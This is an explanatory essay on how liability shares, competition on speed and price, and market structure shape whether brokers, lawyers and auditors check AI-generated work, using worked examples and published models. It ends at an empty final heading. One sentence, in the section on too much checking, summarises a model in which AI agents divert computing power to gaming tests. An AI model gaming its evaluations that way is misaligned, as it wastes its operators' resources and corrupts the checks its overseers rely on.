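# How competition affects the checking of AI output by brokers, lawyers and auditors

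## Why customers cannot see whether AI work was checked

Mortgage brokers, lawyers and auditors are intermediaries, meaning firms or professionals that earn fees by preparing, passing on or vouching for information that others rely on. More and more of their work starts as AI output, which is text, figures or documents made by an AI system, whether the intermediary or a client ran it. AI output contains errors, so somebody has to check it, which means looking for those errors before anyone uses the work or passes it on. Economists writing about AI usually call this verification. Checking takes skilled people's time, and the finished document looks much the same whether or not anyone checked it. Whether a firm checks anyway depends a good deal on who pays for the work and who is harmed when it is wrong.

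### A loan file, a brief and an audit test

A borrower who owns a rental flat asks a broker for a mortgage. The broker has to work out from leases, tax returns and bank statements how much of the rent counts as income, and may give part of the job to an AI tool. US loan firms have begun to use such tools, according to *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The lender usually pays the broker a commission when the loan closes. The lender and any investor who buys the loan rely on the income figure. If it is too high, the borrower may face repayments they cannot afford, and the lender or investor may lose money. Brokers write 81.6% of new home loans in Australia, according to *Broker bodies spell out what to do when loan documents look altered* (Martin, 2026).

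Errors in the income reported on mortgage applications surface slowly. Fannie Mae, the government-backed company that buys mortgages from US lenders, reviews random samples of loans it already owns. *Understand Top Defects to Help Strengthen Loan Quality* (Fannie Mae, June 2026) ranked miscalculated rental income third among the significant defects in loans the company acquired in the second half of 2025. A dispute can take years to reach court. *Rocket Mortgage Says Broker Faked Borrower Records on Two Loans* (Romero, 2026) describes a suit that the lender Rocket Mortgage filed in September 2026 over loans that closed in November 2022 and January 2023. Rocket alleges that a broker sent it fabricated income and employment records, that investors noticed problems, and that Rocket had to buy both loans back. No court has ruled on the allegations, and they do not concern AI, but an AI error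 would pass from broker to lender to investor in the same way.

In June 2025 Steven Feldman, a lawyer in New York, filed a brief asking a federal court to dismiss a trademark suit against his client, Affable Avenue. Fourteen of the 60 cases in the brief did not exist, as Judge Katherine Polk Failla recounts in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. The client pays for a brief that the judge and the other parties rely on. Two days after the filing, a lawyer for another defendant sent Feldman a list of the bad citations, and told the court four days later. Feldman's next filings contained more false citations. In February 2026 Failla entered default judgment against Affable, which lost the case without a decision on its defences. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the client's remaining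 remedy is presumably a malpractice suit against the lawyer.

An auditor who tests a company's revenue traditionally picks a sample of sales contracts, reads them and compares their terms with what the company booked. AI tools can now do the reading. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK audit regulator, uses contract review for revenue testing as a worked example, according to its *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). The audited company pays the audit fee, but investors and lenders rely on the audit opinion and lose money if the revenue is false.

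An error in that test may never surface. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), a US industry body, points out that only one of the 312 audits that the US regulator reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement (a correction of the published accounts). CAQ offers the number as context for alarming inspection reports, because a "deficiency" generally means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion, and the accounts may still be right. That is fair, but the number could also be low because nobody collected the evidence that would expose some wrong accounts. UK inspections run about a year behind the audits and have not caught up with AI use, according to DataSnipper, an audit software vendor reporting on a talk by an FRC speaker.

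| | Broker's income figure | Lawyer's brief | Auditor's sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Usually the lender, by commission | The client | The audited company |
| Who relies on it | Lender, loan investors | Judge, other parties | Investors, lenders |
| Who is harmed by an error | Borrower, lender, loan investors | Client, other parties, the court | Investors, lenders |
| Time to surface | Months to years | Two days in *Flycatcher* | A year or more, possibly never |

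### Mistakes by the tool and forgeries by the client

The best-known fault of AI tools is hallucination, which the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) defines as information that a language model has fabricated. In a legal brief, this means citing a case, quotation or study that does not exist. The FRC also lists omissions, distortions of meaning, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. Some of these faults are harder to catch than an invented case. Anyone with a court database can look up a citation, but to find a clause missing from a contract summary, the reviewer has to go back to the contract.

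The mistakes mortgage tools make are more mundane. Toles and colleagues gave seven language models questions that loan officers ask about bank statements, and the best scored 80.8% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong and missing items. Newer models have appeared since, so the study is a better guide to the types of error than to current error rates. The best-scoring model, for example, treated a personal loan as a "buy now, pay later" purchase and all wire transfers as international. A loan officer can catch such errors by reading the bank statement alongside the answer.

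Comparing the AI's output with the bank statement doesn't help if the statement is forged. If a client has altered a salary credit, a tool that reads the statement perfectly will still report the false salary. Peter Idziak, the attorney in Sexton (2026), *Fraudsters can now fake a loan estimate with AI, attorney warns*, argues that verification matters more now that a convincing fake bank statement takes seconds to make. Source verification works against such forgeries. It means confirming a fact with the body that holds the record, such as a bank, instead of inspecting a document. Two managers at Australian broker groups recommend it in Martin (2026), *AI-altered loan documents put broker verification under scrutiny*. One of them, Christa Malkin, adds that a borrower can stage real salary payments to mislead. The bank's own data will then match the false claim, and only questioning the borrower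 will expose it.

Fannie Mae's defect list separates "misrepresentation of income" from "incorrect income calculation". Anyone who collects figures on AI errors needs to make the same distinction, because recalculating an income won't detect a forged payslip, and a data feed from the bank won't stop a tool from adding up the wrong deposits. In court filings, looking up a case in a court database catches both kinds of problem, since it exposes an invented citation whether it came from the lawyer's tool or the client's own research.

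### Credence goods, hidden effort and harm to outsiders

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) cites an article on the subject titled "On doctors, mechanics, and computer specialists". A mechanic's customer, for example, goes home with a working car but does not know whether it needed the new part. Similarly, a borrower whose loan closes cannot tell from the loan whether the broker checked the income figure or relied on an AI tool that happened to get it right.

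Even a suspicious customer learns little from a spot check. Forty-six of Feldman's 60 cases were real, so a client who looked up three at random would have had a 44% chance of finding that all three were real. The opposing side's lawyers have both the training and the motive to read every citation, so a brief is much less of a credence good for the opponent than for the client who pays for it. An audit is a credence good for nearly everyone who depends on it, because investors see the auditor's opinion but not the contracts behind it.

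In theory, competition can solve this problem if customers can verify what the expert did, because experts can then commit to honest service. The evidence for this theory is weak. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) notes that experiments with people often failed to support it. The paper also reports simulations with language models as both customers and experts, in which no customer approached an expert even when customers could verify what the expert did. How models behave in a simplified game is weak evidence of how mortgage borrowers behave. But the theory's condition still matters here, because customers usually cannot verify that AI output was checked.

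That allows moral hazard, which here means hidden effort. One party decides how hard to work, and another bears part of the loss if the work is poor but cannot observe that decision. In Feldman's case, the missing checks came to light because another defendant's lawyer found the false citations. Feldman then admitted to gaps in the checking, first in an email to that lawyer and later under oath. Lenders try to protect themselves by contract. Rocket's agreement made the broker responsible for false information in every loan package, yet Rocket says the broker ignored its demand to buy the loans back. Romero remarks that such clauses are worth only what a lender will spend on enforcing them. For audits, the FRC holds that accountability is unchanged when a tool does the work, but investors still cannot see how carefully anyone reviewed the tool's reading of the contracts. A signature on a review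 form does not prove careful review either, because mandatory verification can "become ceremonial", according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026).

An externality is a harm (or benefit) that falls on people outside the deal. The investors who buy a mortgage did not hire the broker, and a company's shareholders usually have no contract with its auditor for the opinion they read. In litigation, the outsiders include opposing lawyers, who spend hours looking for cases that do not exist. In what appears to be the *Flycatcher* case, the judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Haber argues in *The Invisible Ripple Effect* that the harm goes further, as fabricated citations pass from one brief into shared collections and court opinions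 until they look like real law. This wider harm is, for now, much harder to measure than the opposing lawyers' wasted hours, which are documented.

Moral hazard and externalities often occur together, but they need different remedies. If a company could watch its auditor check every contract, the auditor's effort would no longer be hidden, but the company might still prefer a cheaper audit because much of the benefit of careful work goes to investors. Either problem can lead to under-checking, which is less checking than the total harm from errors, including harm to others, would justify.

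### Three reasons for leaving work unchecked

Work can go unchecked without being under-checked, because some checks cost more than the harm they would prevent to everyone affected. Having a second lawyer read an internal scheduling note is one example. Such checks may be becoming more common. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which the cost of automating work falls exponentially while the cost of verifying it stays tied to human time, so AI systems produce more than people can afford to verify. Where the stakes are low, a rule that forced firms to check this work would waste money.

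With over-trust, the check would be worth doing, but the person responsible believes the tool has made it unnecessary. Psychologists call this automation bias, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms of it. People follow wrong advice (errors of commission), and they miss problems that the tool did not flag (errors of omission). Errors of omission are a particular danger in auditing. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) proposes tools that read every document instead of a sample and show the auditor the exceptions. This improves coverage, but the auditor is not shown a contract that the tool misreads as normal.

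Running the work through AI again is a weak safeguard against over-trust if the second system tends to make the same errors as the first. In the mortgage test by Toles and colleagues, the best-scoring model was 10.7 times as likely to get a question wrong on a second set of documents if it had got it wrong on the first. Most of its errors came from stable false beliefs, which a repeat run will tend to reproduce. Feldman described running three rounds of AI review before filing the brief with 14 invented cases.

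The remaining reason is competitive pressure. The firm knows that checking is worthwhile, but checking makes it slower or more expensive than its rivals, and customers who cannot see the difference go elsewhere. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, reports the view of Catalini and colleagues that such pressure gives companies a motive to deploy AI systems before people have fully checked them. That view comes from an economic model, not from observed firms. Haber likewise writes that clients' demands for lower costs push law firms towards AI. The support offered for those demands goes back to a 2007 speech by Cisco's chief legal officer, long before lawyers had generative AI. It is also evidence about why firms would adopt AI tools, and a firm that adopts one under pressure from clients can still check everything the tool produces.

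A firm with no rivals might also check too little if others bear most of the loss, which is an externality. Competition adds another cost to checking, the business lost to faster or cheaper firms. Evidence of competitive pressure has to show that this added cost reduces checking. For example, firms might check less when rivals speed up, or be willing to check more if a rule bound everyone. If firms check too little because they trust AI too much, they should be surprised by their error rates and check more once they see them, whatever their rivals do. If a check costs more than the harm it would prevent, a firm would skip it even if it had to pay for all the harm.

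Feldman's explanations show how hard it is in practice to sort out why work went unchecked. He said he had given up a legal database because of its "prohibitive cost". But the bar association's library offered public access to the big databases, and his client stood to lose the whole case, so checking was worth the expense. He also said he had trusted citations that a research tool supplied. That may explain the June brief, but it is a poor explanation for the August one, which contained another invented citation after the judge had warned him in writing. Finally, he said he lacked the time to visit the library. A lawyer who takes on too much low-fee work to keep clients might say the same, but so might a disorganised one. The case is very weak evidence of competitive pressure, because Failla's account contains no evidence of rivals or departing clients, and she disbelieved much of what Feldman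 told her.

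## Working out how much checking pays for a single firm

Suppose a mortgage broker with no rivals uses an AI tool to work out borrowers' incomes. A check costs $100 of a skilled person's time and catches every error. Without checks, 5% of files contain an error, and each error does $10,000 of harm in total to the borrower, the lender and whoever buys the loan. (The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) Checking a file prevents 5% × $10,000 = $500 of harm on average, which is more than the $100 cost, so the broker should check every file if everybody's losses count.

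The broker bears only part of the losses, though. The liability share is the part of the expected harm from an error that the firm ends up paying through penalties, claims or lost business. With a share of 15%, a check saves the broker only $75. A broker who looks only at the money will skip it, and each skipped check leaves everyone, in total, $400 worse off.

In general:

- Society gains from a check when error rate × harm > cost of the check.
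- The firm gains from it when error rate × harm × liability share > cost of the check.

The break-even share is the cost of the check divided by (error rate × harm), which here is $100 ÷ $500, or 20%. Above that share, a firm will check of its own accord.

Factories have long used the same arithmetic. The quality expert W. E. Deming advised them to inspect every part if the fraction of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a bad one, and otherwise to inspect none. Papadakis reviewed several manufacturing examples and found that they followed this rule. In the broker's case, checking is worthwhile for society above an error rate of 1%, but for the broker, who pays $1,500 for an average error, it is worthwhile only above 6.7%. At error rates in between, the broker checks too little. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM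 Defectives*, finds the formula logically sound but warns that the cost of accepting a bad part is hard to assess, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. Lost business is probably also the hardest part of an intermediary's liability share to measure.

The choice is all or nothing only because every file in the example is alike. A broker who knows that the tool gets 10% of rental incomes wrong would save $150 by checking each file that includes rental income, and would check only those files.

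### Why firms pay for only part of the harm

In principle, courts could make the firm's rule match society's. Under the test that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm times the size of that harm. The broker who skips the $100 check is negligent by that test. But a negligent firm pays only if somebody traces the error to it and can then collect damages.

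In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call the first of these obstacles the disappearing defendant problem, where nobody brings the injurer to court, and the second the judgment proof problem, where the injurer does not pay the appropriate damages. Either problem can produce the broker's 15%. Suppose lenders trace 30% of errors to the broker, who then pays $5,000 each time. The expected penalty, or the average cost to the firm of leaving a file unchecked, is 5% × 30% × $5,000 = $75. The expected penalty would also be $75 if lenders traced every error to the broker but the broker had only $1,500 to pay with.

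A regulator needs to know which of these problems it faces. If the problem is tracing, making the broker pay the full $10,000 whenever an error is traced would raise the share to 30%, and checking would pay. A broker with only $1,500 would not respond to the larger bill. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, stresses that both firms and individuals can face judgments larger than their assets and insurance combined. Shavell (2005) adds that people in this position take too little care and also do too much of the harmful activity. A broker with few assets would therefore skip checks and take on more AI-prepared files than it should.

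### Checks that miss errors, and errors that cost money to fix

Real checks miss some errors. If the broker's check catches 80% of errors, it saves society $400 and the broker $60, and the break-even share rises from 20% to 25%.

The cost of fixing errors makes a bigger difference. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can hand a task to an AI system, decides how hard to check the result, and redoes the task on finding an error. In the model, catching an error is worth the amount at stake times the chance that the redone work is right, minus the cost of redoing it. Suppose the broker's check again catches everything, but redoing a file costs $1,000 and succeeds 90% of the time. The check now saves society 5% × ($9,000 − $1,000) = $400. It saves the broker only 5% × ($1,350 − $1,000) = $17.50, because the broker pays the full cost of redoing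 the file but bears only 15% of the harm. The share of the harm the broker must bear to break even on checking rises to 33%. So a firm that seems to bear enough of the harm to make checking pay may still prefer not to know about its errors.

A check can also stop good work. In an experiment in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026), instructions that combined checking with liability reduced correct deliveries as well as defective ones. The experiment changed only the instructions and deducted no money, so it is weak evidence of how firms would react to a real penalty. In the example, if the check wrongly stops 2% of sound files and each stopped file costs the broker $1,000 in lost commission, checking costs $19 more per file.

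Firms can also check lightly. Huang and colleagues assume that each extra bit of effort catches fewer errors than the last, which seems right for most reviews. Say the first $20 of checking, a quick look at the latest bank statement, catches 60% of errors, and another $80 of work catches the rest. The quick look saves the broker $45, so it is worth doing. The remaining $80 of work would save society $200 but the broker only $30, so the broker skips it and the file still gets a signed review.

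### Why a better tool can lead to more unchecked errors

Now go back to the simple check, which catches everything, and let the AI tool improve.

| Error rate | Saved for society by a $100 check | Break-even share | Saved for a firm with a 15% share | Saved for a firm with a 40% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 | 10% | $150 (checks) | $400 (checks) |
| 5% | $500 | 20% | $75 (skips) | $200 (checks) |
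| 2% | $200 | 50% | $30 (skips) | $80 (skips) |
| 1% | $100 | 100% | $15 (skips) | $40 (skips) |
| 0.5% | $50 | None | $7.50 (skips) | $20 (skips) |

When the error rate falls from 5% to 2%, the break-even share rises from 20% to 50%, so firms with shares between those figures stop checking. In the case of the firm with a 40% share, the better tool leaves society worse off. At 5%, the firm spent $100 a file on checks and caught every error. At 2%, it spends nothing on checks, and the errors it lets through cause an average of $200 of harm per file. Society is back where it started only when the error rate falls to 1%, where a check costs as much as the harm it prevents. At 0.5%, skipping the check is efficient, and a rule that still required it would waste $50 a file.

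With the better tool, more firms skip checks, but each skipped check does less harm. The loss to society falls from $400 a file at a 5% error rate to $100 at 2%. Firms that were already skipping checks at 5% therefore do less harm than before, and the overall effect depends on how many other firms stop checking. These figures assume that the harm from an error stays the same. If firms use the better tool on larger loans, and an error now costs $20,000, checking is still clearly worthwhile at an error rate of 1%.

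The change can also be sudden. Huang and colleagues show that a tiny difference in a worker's checking ability, or in the quality of the AI, can move the worker from careful checking to none. In the example, the broker with the 15% share goes from checking every file to checking none when the tool's error rate falls from 7% to 6%.

The calculation so far assumes that the $100 buys a real check. In practice an employee has to do the checking, and the employee may have less at stake than the firm. In one illustration by Huang and colleagues, success instead of failure is worth 26 units to the institution and 14 to the worker. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) examines what happens when an employer cannot see how hard a reviewer works and pays for correct results. If a reviewer considers the effort of careful checking equivalent to losing $50, and 5% of files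 contain errors, checking raises the chance that a file is correct by only five percentage points. The employer would therefore have to offer a bonus of $1,000 per correct file to make the effort worthwhile. The bonus rises to $2,500 at an error rate of 2% and $5,000 at 1%. The employer pays it on almost every file, since most would have been correct without checking.

Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct results, the pay needed to keep a reviewer checking grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Under other bonus formulas based on accuracy, the cost may grow more slowly, but it still grows without limit as p approaches zero. The proof relies on pay never being negative. An employer who could fine a reviewer $5,000 for each missed error would not need the bonus, but few employees would accept such a contract.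 The proof also relies on the employer being unable to see the reviewer's effort. A firm that can see whether the reviewer opened the bank statement can pay for that instead. Yin and colleagues also propose planting errors and rewarding reviewers who catch them.

These results build on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon at the Wharton School. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational manager facing this problem might rely entirely on the AI and accept occasional failures, put off adopting it, or choose a less reliable tool because it keeps people alert. In a trade where others bear most of the harm, relying entirely on the AI looks the most tempting.

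The rule also assumes that the firm knows the tool's error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a theoretical result by De Véricourt and Gurkan that people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they explore too little. A firm that stops checking no longer finds out how often the tool is wrong. Baudin describes a formula, Laplace's rule of succession, for estimating a defect rate from a clean record. After 99 files without an error, it gives a 1 in 101 chance of an error in the next file, just under the 1% at which checking stops being worthwhile for society. But a tool with a true error rate of 2% will produce 99 clean files in a row about 14% of the time. Even a firm that paid for all the harm might then stop checking too early and never discover its mistake, so raising the liability share won't correct this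 kind of over-trust. The error rate can also change, because an AI vendor can change its model between one file and the next. Deming's criterion, as Papadakis points out, assumes that somebody monitors the process continuously.

### When one firm's checking helps other firms

In the example, the broker's check helps only the people who rely on that file. Catalini and colleagues assume that checking also produces precedents, tools and safety knowledge that everyone can use. Each firm that uses AI pays for all of its own checking while others share the benefit, so firms check too little.

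Their formal version has a large number of identical deployers. Each chooses an amount of checking v at a cost κ(v), and each extra unit of checking costs more than the one before. The deployers' combined effort is 𝒱. More combined effort raises s_v, the share of AI work that people can affordably check. L_a is the amount of AI work, and τ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely the AI systems follow what people intended. The harm from unchecked work is (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a, and each deployer takes into account only a fraction ϑ of it. Deployers then check up to the point where

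κ′(v) = ϑ(1 − τ)L_a × ∂s_v/∂𝒱

The left side is the cost of a little more checking. The right side is the harm it would prevent, multiplied by ϑ. A planner who cared about everyone would set ϑ at 1. Because extra checking gets steadily more expensive, deployers with any smaller ϑ check less than the planner would choose. With ϑ at 15%, for example, deployers stop when another dollar of checking would still prevent $6.67 of harm.

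This derivation has a gap. If there are so many deployers that each one is negligible, no single deployer can change 𝒱. A deployer that cared only about its fraction of the total harm would therefore not check at all, even with ϑ at 1. The equation works only if each deployer acts as though its own effort changed 𝒱 one for one. Catalini and colleagues present their extensions as sketches and leave the full treatment to a later version, so the gap may be fixable, but it affects what the result implies for liability.

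A firm that pays for all of its own errors can still have a ϑ below 1. Suppose a broker's tool has an error rate of 0.8%, so a check prevents $80 of harm on the broker's own file, and reporting the errors found helps the vendor improve the tool, which saves other brokers' customers $50 per check. The check costs $100 and is worth $130 to society. A broker with a 100% liability share would still skip it, because it would spend $100 to avoid $80 in liability. If one firm's checking does help others, full liability for its own errors would not be enough to make it do every check worth doing.

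One firm's checking may not often help others, at least in these three trades. A broker who confirms one borrower's salary with a bank learns nothing that makes another broker's file easier to check. An auditor who discovers that a contract-reading tool misses a certain clause has learned something useful to every other user of the tool, but has a reason not to tell competitors. Catalini and colleagues similarly advise companies to build up checking tools and proprietary data as a "moat" against competitors. A firm that keeps what it learns to itself doesn't make checking easier for others, but it gets more of the benefit of its own work, which should make it check more.

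The broker with a 15% share checks too little even when its checks help no other broker, so the main conclusion does not depend on the shared benefit. Elsewhere in their paper, Catalini and colleagues describe a firm choosing its checking budget without spillovers. The budget rises with the firm's liability and falls as the AI becomes better aligned, as in the broker's arithmetic. It also rises with the amount of AI work, an effect missing from the example because every check costs the same $100. If checking instead requires a $50,000 data subscription, the broker with the 15% share needs 667 files a year to justify buying it, whereas the subscription is worth buying for society as a whole above 100 files.

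Economic theory can also predict too much checking. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents divert computing power to gaming tests, and whose owners can pay for checks that discourage this. When all firms check more, they produce more and bid up wages, which lowers the return each owner expected from checking. If the agents' behaviour poses no risk to the wider economy, owners can end up buying slightly too much checking. If it does pose such a risk, they may buy too much or too little. But owners in this model bear the direct cost of their own agents' wasted effort, and the extra checking has to be widespread enough to raise wages across the economy. Neither condition holds for a broker deciding whether to spend $100 checking a file whose errors will mostly hurt a lender.

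## Adding rivals who compete on speed and price

Now give the broker a competitor. Two brokers share 100 files, and each file earns its broker $300 before the cost of checking. A check still costs $100. If both brokers check, or neither does, they answer equally fast and get 50 files each. If only one of them skips the checks, that broker answers sooner and wins 70 of the 100 files. The 20 extra files are its speed advantage, meaning the extra business a firm wins by answering sooner because it skips checking. (These numbers are invented too.)

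Let x be the expected penalty for each unchecked file, including any business the broker loses later because customers hear about the errors. A broker who checks earns $200 a file, and a broker who skips checking earns $300 − x. If skipping brought in no extra files, a broker would earn at least as much by checking whenever x was at least $100, just as a broker with no rivals would.

With the speed advantage, the answer depends on what the other broker does. Suppose both check, so that each earns 50 × $200 = $10,000. A broker who stops checking would earn 70 × ($300 − x). Both keep checking only if

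50 × 200 ≥ 70 × (300 − x), which means x ≥ 157 (rounded).

Now suppose neither checks. A broker who starts checking becomes the slow one and keeps only 30 files. That is worth doing only if

30 × 200 > 50 × (300 − x), which means x > 180.

Between $157 and $180, both outcomes are stable. If the brokers already check, neither gains by stopping, and if they don't, neither gains by starting.

| Expected penalty x | Each broker's profit if both check | Profit of a broker who alone skips | Each broker's profit if both skip | Profit of a broker who alone checks | Stable outcome |
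|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $75 | $10,000 | $15,750 | $11,250 | $6,000 | Both skip |
| $150 | $10,000 | $10,500 | $7,500 | $6,000 | Both skip |
| $170 | $10,000 | $9,100 | $6,500 | $6,000 | Either |
| $200 | $10,000 | $7,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 | Both check |

An unchecked file does $500 of harm on average, so the three thresholds correspond to liability shares of 20%, 31% and 36%. A broker with a 25% share would check if it had no rivals, but not in this market. Competition raises the required share by more as the tool improves. At an error rate of 2%, average harm is $200 a file, and brokers would need a 79% share to keep checking and a 90% share to start. At 1.5%, average harm is $150, so checking still benefits society by more than its $100 cost, but even brokers who paid for all the harm would stop.

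At a penalty of $150, each broker earns $7,500 when neither checks and would earn $10,000 if both did, so both would welcome a rule that bound them equally. At $75, they earn more when neither checks and would probably oppose such a rule. A regulator can therefore learn from how firms respond to a proposed rule. Firms that ask for a checking rule as long as it covers their rivals are behaving as if in the first situation. If firms resist any rule, competition may not be the main problem, because a liability share of 15% is too low for checking to pay even without a rival.

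In the game, a market can also get stuck with neither broker checking. At $170, each then earns $3,500 less than if both checked, but the first to resume checking loses another $500. A temporary rule requiring both to check could therefore have a lasting effect, since neither would want to stop when it expired. At $150, both would stop as soon as the rule expired.

### What price competition adds

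Suppose the brokers answer equally fast and customers choose the cheaper one. Skipping a check saves $100 and costs x, so the broker who skips can undercut the other if x is below $100, and the broker who checks can do so if x is above $100. Price competition alone therefore doesn't change the threshold at which a profit-seeking broker checks. But a broker who checks because it seems right, even when it doesn't pay, can now be undercut by one who skips.

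*Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) explains why such brokers may give up. It assumes that owners value ethical conduct and, as with any normal good, buy more of it as they get richer. When rivals cut costs through conduct that most people condemn, market prices fall, which lowers the owner's income and makes the owner less willing to pay for good behaviour. Shleifer applies this argument to child labour, bribery, executive pay, manipulated company earnings and the commercialisation of universities. During the technology bubble around 2000, for example, a young firm that reported its earnings conservatively would have paid more for capital than its competitors and might not have survived, so earnings manipulation could have spread even without greed.

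When skipping checks gives brokers a speed advantage, checking on principle costs more and is harder to afford. Take the broker with the 15% liability share, for whom x is $75. Without a speed advantage, that broker gives up $1,250 by checking all 50 files. If skipping wins extra files and the rival skips, the broker earns $6,000 by checking instead of $11,250 by skipping. Checking then costs $5,250, nearly half the profit from skipping.

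Shleifer is not convinced by some economists' argument that markets will cure such problems in the long run as customers and investors learn to avoid the offenders, because honest firms may fail first. Appeals to conscience work best on firms with profits to spare, such as Nike or the richest universities, and regulation is less effective where the state enforces it poorly. Shleifer still expects competition to be good for ethics in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and richer people will pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through government enforcement. Growth also tends to make people's moral views less tribal and to put more weight on cooperation.

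Both reasons concern whole economies over decades, so they give little reassurance to someone supervising mortgage brokers this year. Richer customers also can't pay extra for checking they can't see, although they can pay for inspectors. The essay relies on examples and does not measure how much of the conduct was due to competition.

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute the idea that fiercer competition erodes ethics at all. In their model, each firm chooses a price and a level of ethical conduct, a. The firm settles where

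αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

W(a) is the benefit to society per unit sold, and α is how much the firm cares about that benefit relative to profit. c(a) is the cost per unit, and φ(a) is what the firm's good conduct costs each customer, in money terms. The prime marks denote the effect of slightly more ethical conduct. The equation doesn't depend on how easily customers switch to a rival, so the strength of competition makes no difference. Fiercer competition makes a scrupulous firm lose more customers, but it also cuts the profit on each one, and the two effects cancel exactly.

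In the brokers' market, suppose a customer would pay $30 for a faster answer. A broker who checks can keep that customer by charging $30 less. That discount raises the cost of checking to $130 a file, so checking pays if x is at least $130. This threshold is the same whether the broker has one rival or twenty, and there is no range of x with two stable outcomes. The extra $30 isn't a market failure, because customers value the time saved.

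The result requires prices that can move freely. If someone else sets the price, a firm that checks cannot charge less to make up for the delay, and Dewatripont and Tirole find that stronger competition then lowers standards wherever customers favour the less scrupulous supplier. One firm's lower standards encourage the others to lower theirs, much as in the two-broker game. Their examples of fixed prices include notaries and, in some countries, doctors. Mortgage broking often looks similar, because a broker paid commission by the lender cannot offer the borrower a discount for waiting another day. Lawyers and auditors usually negotiate their fees, so the effects are more likely to cancel out there, provided clients would accept a slower service for a lower fee.

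The cancellation also fails for a firm that would lose money at the standard it prefers. If rivals who skip checks push the price of a file so low that only $90 is left for a $100 check, a conscientious broker has to stop checking or leave the market. In this case, Dewatripont and Tirole reach a conclusion close to Shleifer's. They suggest shielding highly ethical firms and non-profits from the most intense competition, and prefer this to weakening competition policy in general.

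### When rivals compete by having fewer accidents

Competition can also push firms towards safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot, which might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The supplier first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies add their own safety training before they compete.

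They compete in the way described by the French economist Cournot, which means that each firm chooses how much to sell and prices adjust until customers buy it all. The price a firm gets is

1 − (its own sales) − γ × (its rivals' sales)

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures substitutability. Near 0, the firms might as well be in separate markets. Near 1, customers hardly care which firm they use, and a rival's extra sales push down a firm's price almost as much as its own do. Accidents add to the cost of every unit sold, and safety training reduces that cost, with each extra batch of data helping less than the one before.

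A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain to the firm but not to the industry as a whole. Tsoy proves that firms therefore invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise their joint profit. With m firms, a firm's benefit from cutting its accident costs is (2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ) times the industry's benefit. With two firms and γ at 0.5, the factor is 1.33. The effect is the opposite of the brokers' competition for files, because in Tsoy's model safety wins customers.

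Joint profit leaves out the customers, so Tsoy also compares the firms' choices with market welfare, which adds customers' gains from buying to the industry's profits. By that standard, firms overinvest only if γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2. Two firms can never meet this condition, because γ is below 1. Three firms meet it if γ is above about 0.78, and ten firms if it is above about 0.42. With two competitors, the model therefore always predicts that the firms invest too little in safety for a given level of supplier investment, even though each invests more than a cartel would choose.

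Tsoy shows that a firm's own target for safety falls as the number of firms rises, because each firm sells less and has fewer units over which to recover the cost of training. By Tsoy's formulas, with γ at 0.5, a firm facing one rival gains about 15% less from cutting its accident costs than a firm whose product has no substitutes, and a firm facing nine rivals gains 56% less than a firm facing one. The firm with nine rivals still invests slightly more than would maximize market welfare, because the ideal level falls even faster as rivals are added.

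This part of the model applies best to spending that improves every file at once, such as building an automatic comparison of incomes with bank data. A broker with half as many files gains half as much from building it. A $100 check on each file has no such economies of scale, so losing files does not by itself make it less worthwhile to check the next one.

Tsoy's most important assumption for brokers is that the firms selling to customers bear the accident costs, through fines or damage to their reputation. The broker with the 15% share bears few of these costs. Tsoy also assumes that safety training takes no time away from customers, so a careless firm has no speed advantage. The last assumption is that the AI model and its accidents change costs only slightly, which rules out one firm driving another from the market.

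Market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. In an appendix, Tsoy adds the part of this harm that fines on firms don't already cover. If safety work can prevent most of it, the ideal investment in safety rises and underinvestment becomes more likely. If most of it is unavoidable, the ideal investment may fall, because safer firms have lower costs, sell more and so cause more unavoidable accidents. The model doesn't include harm to people who never bought the service, such as the investors who end up with a mortgage.

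### A laboratory race between cautious and careless players

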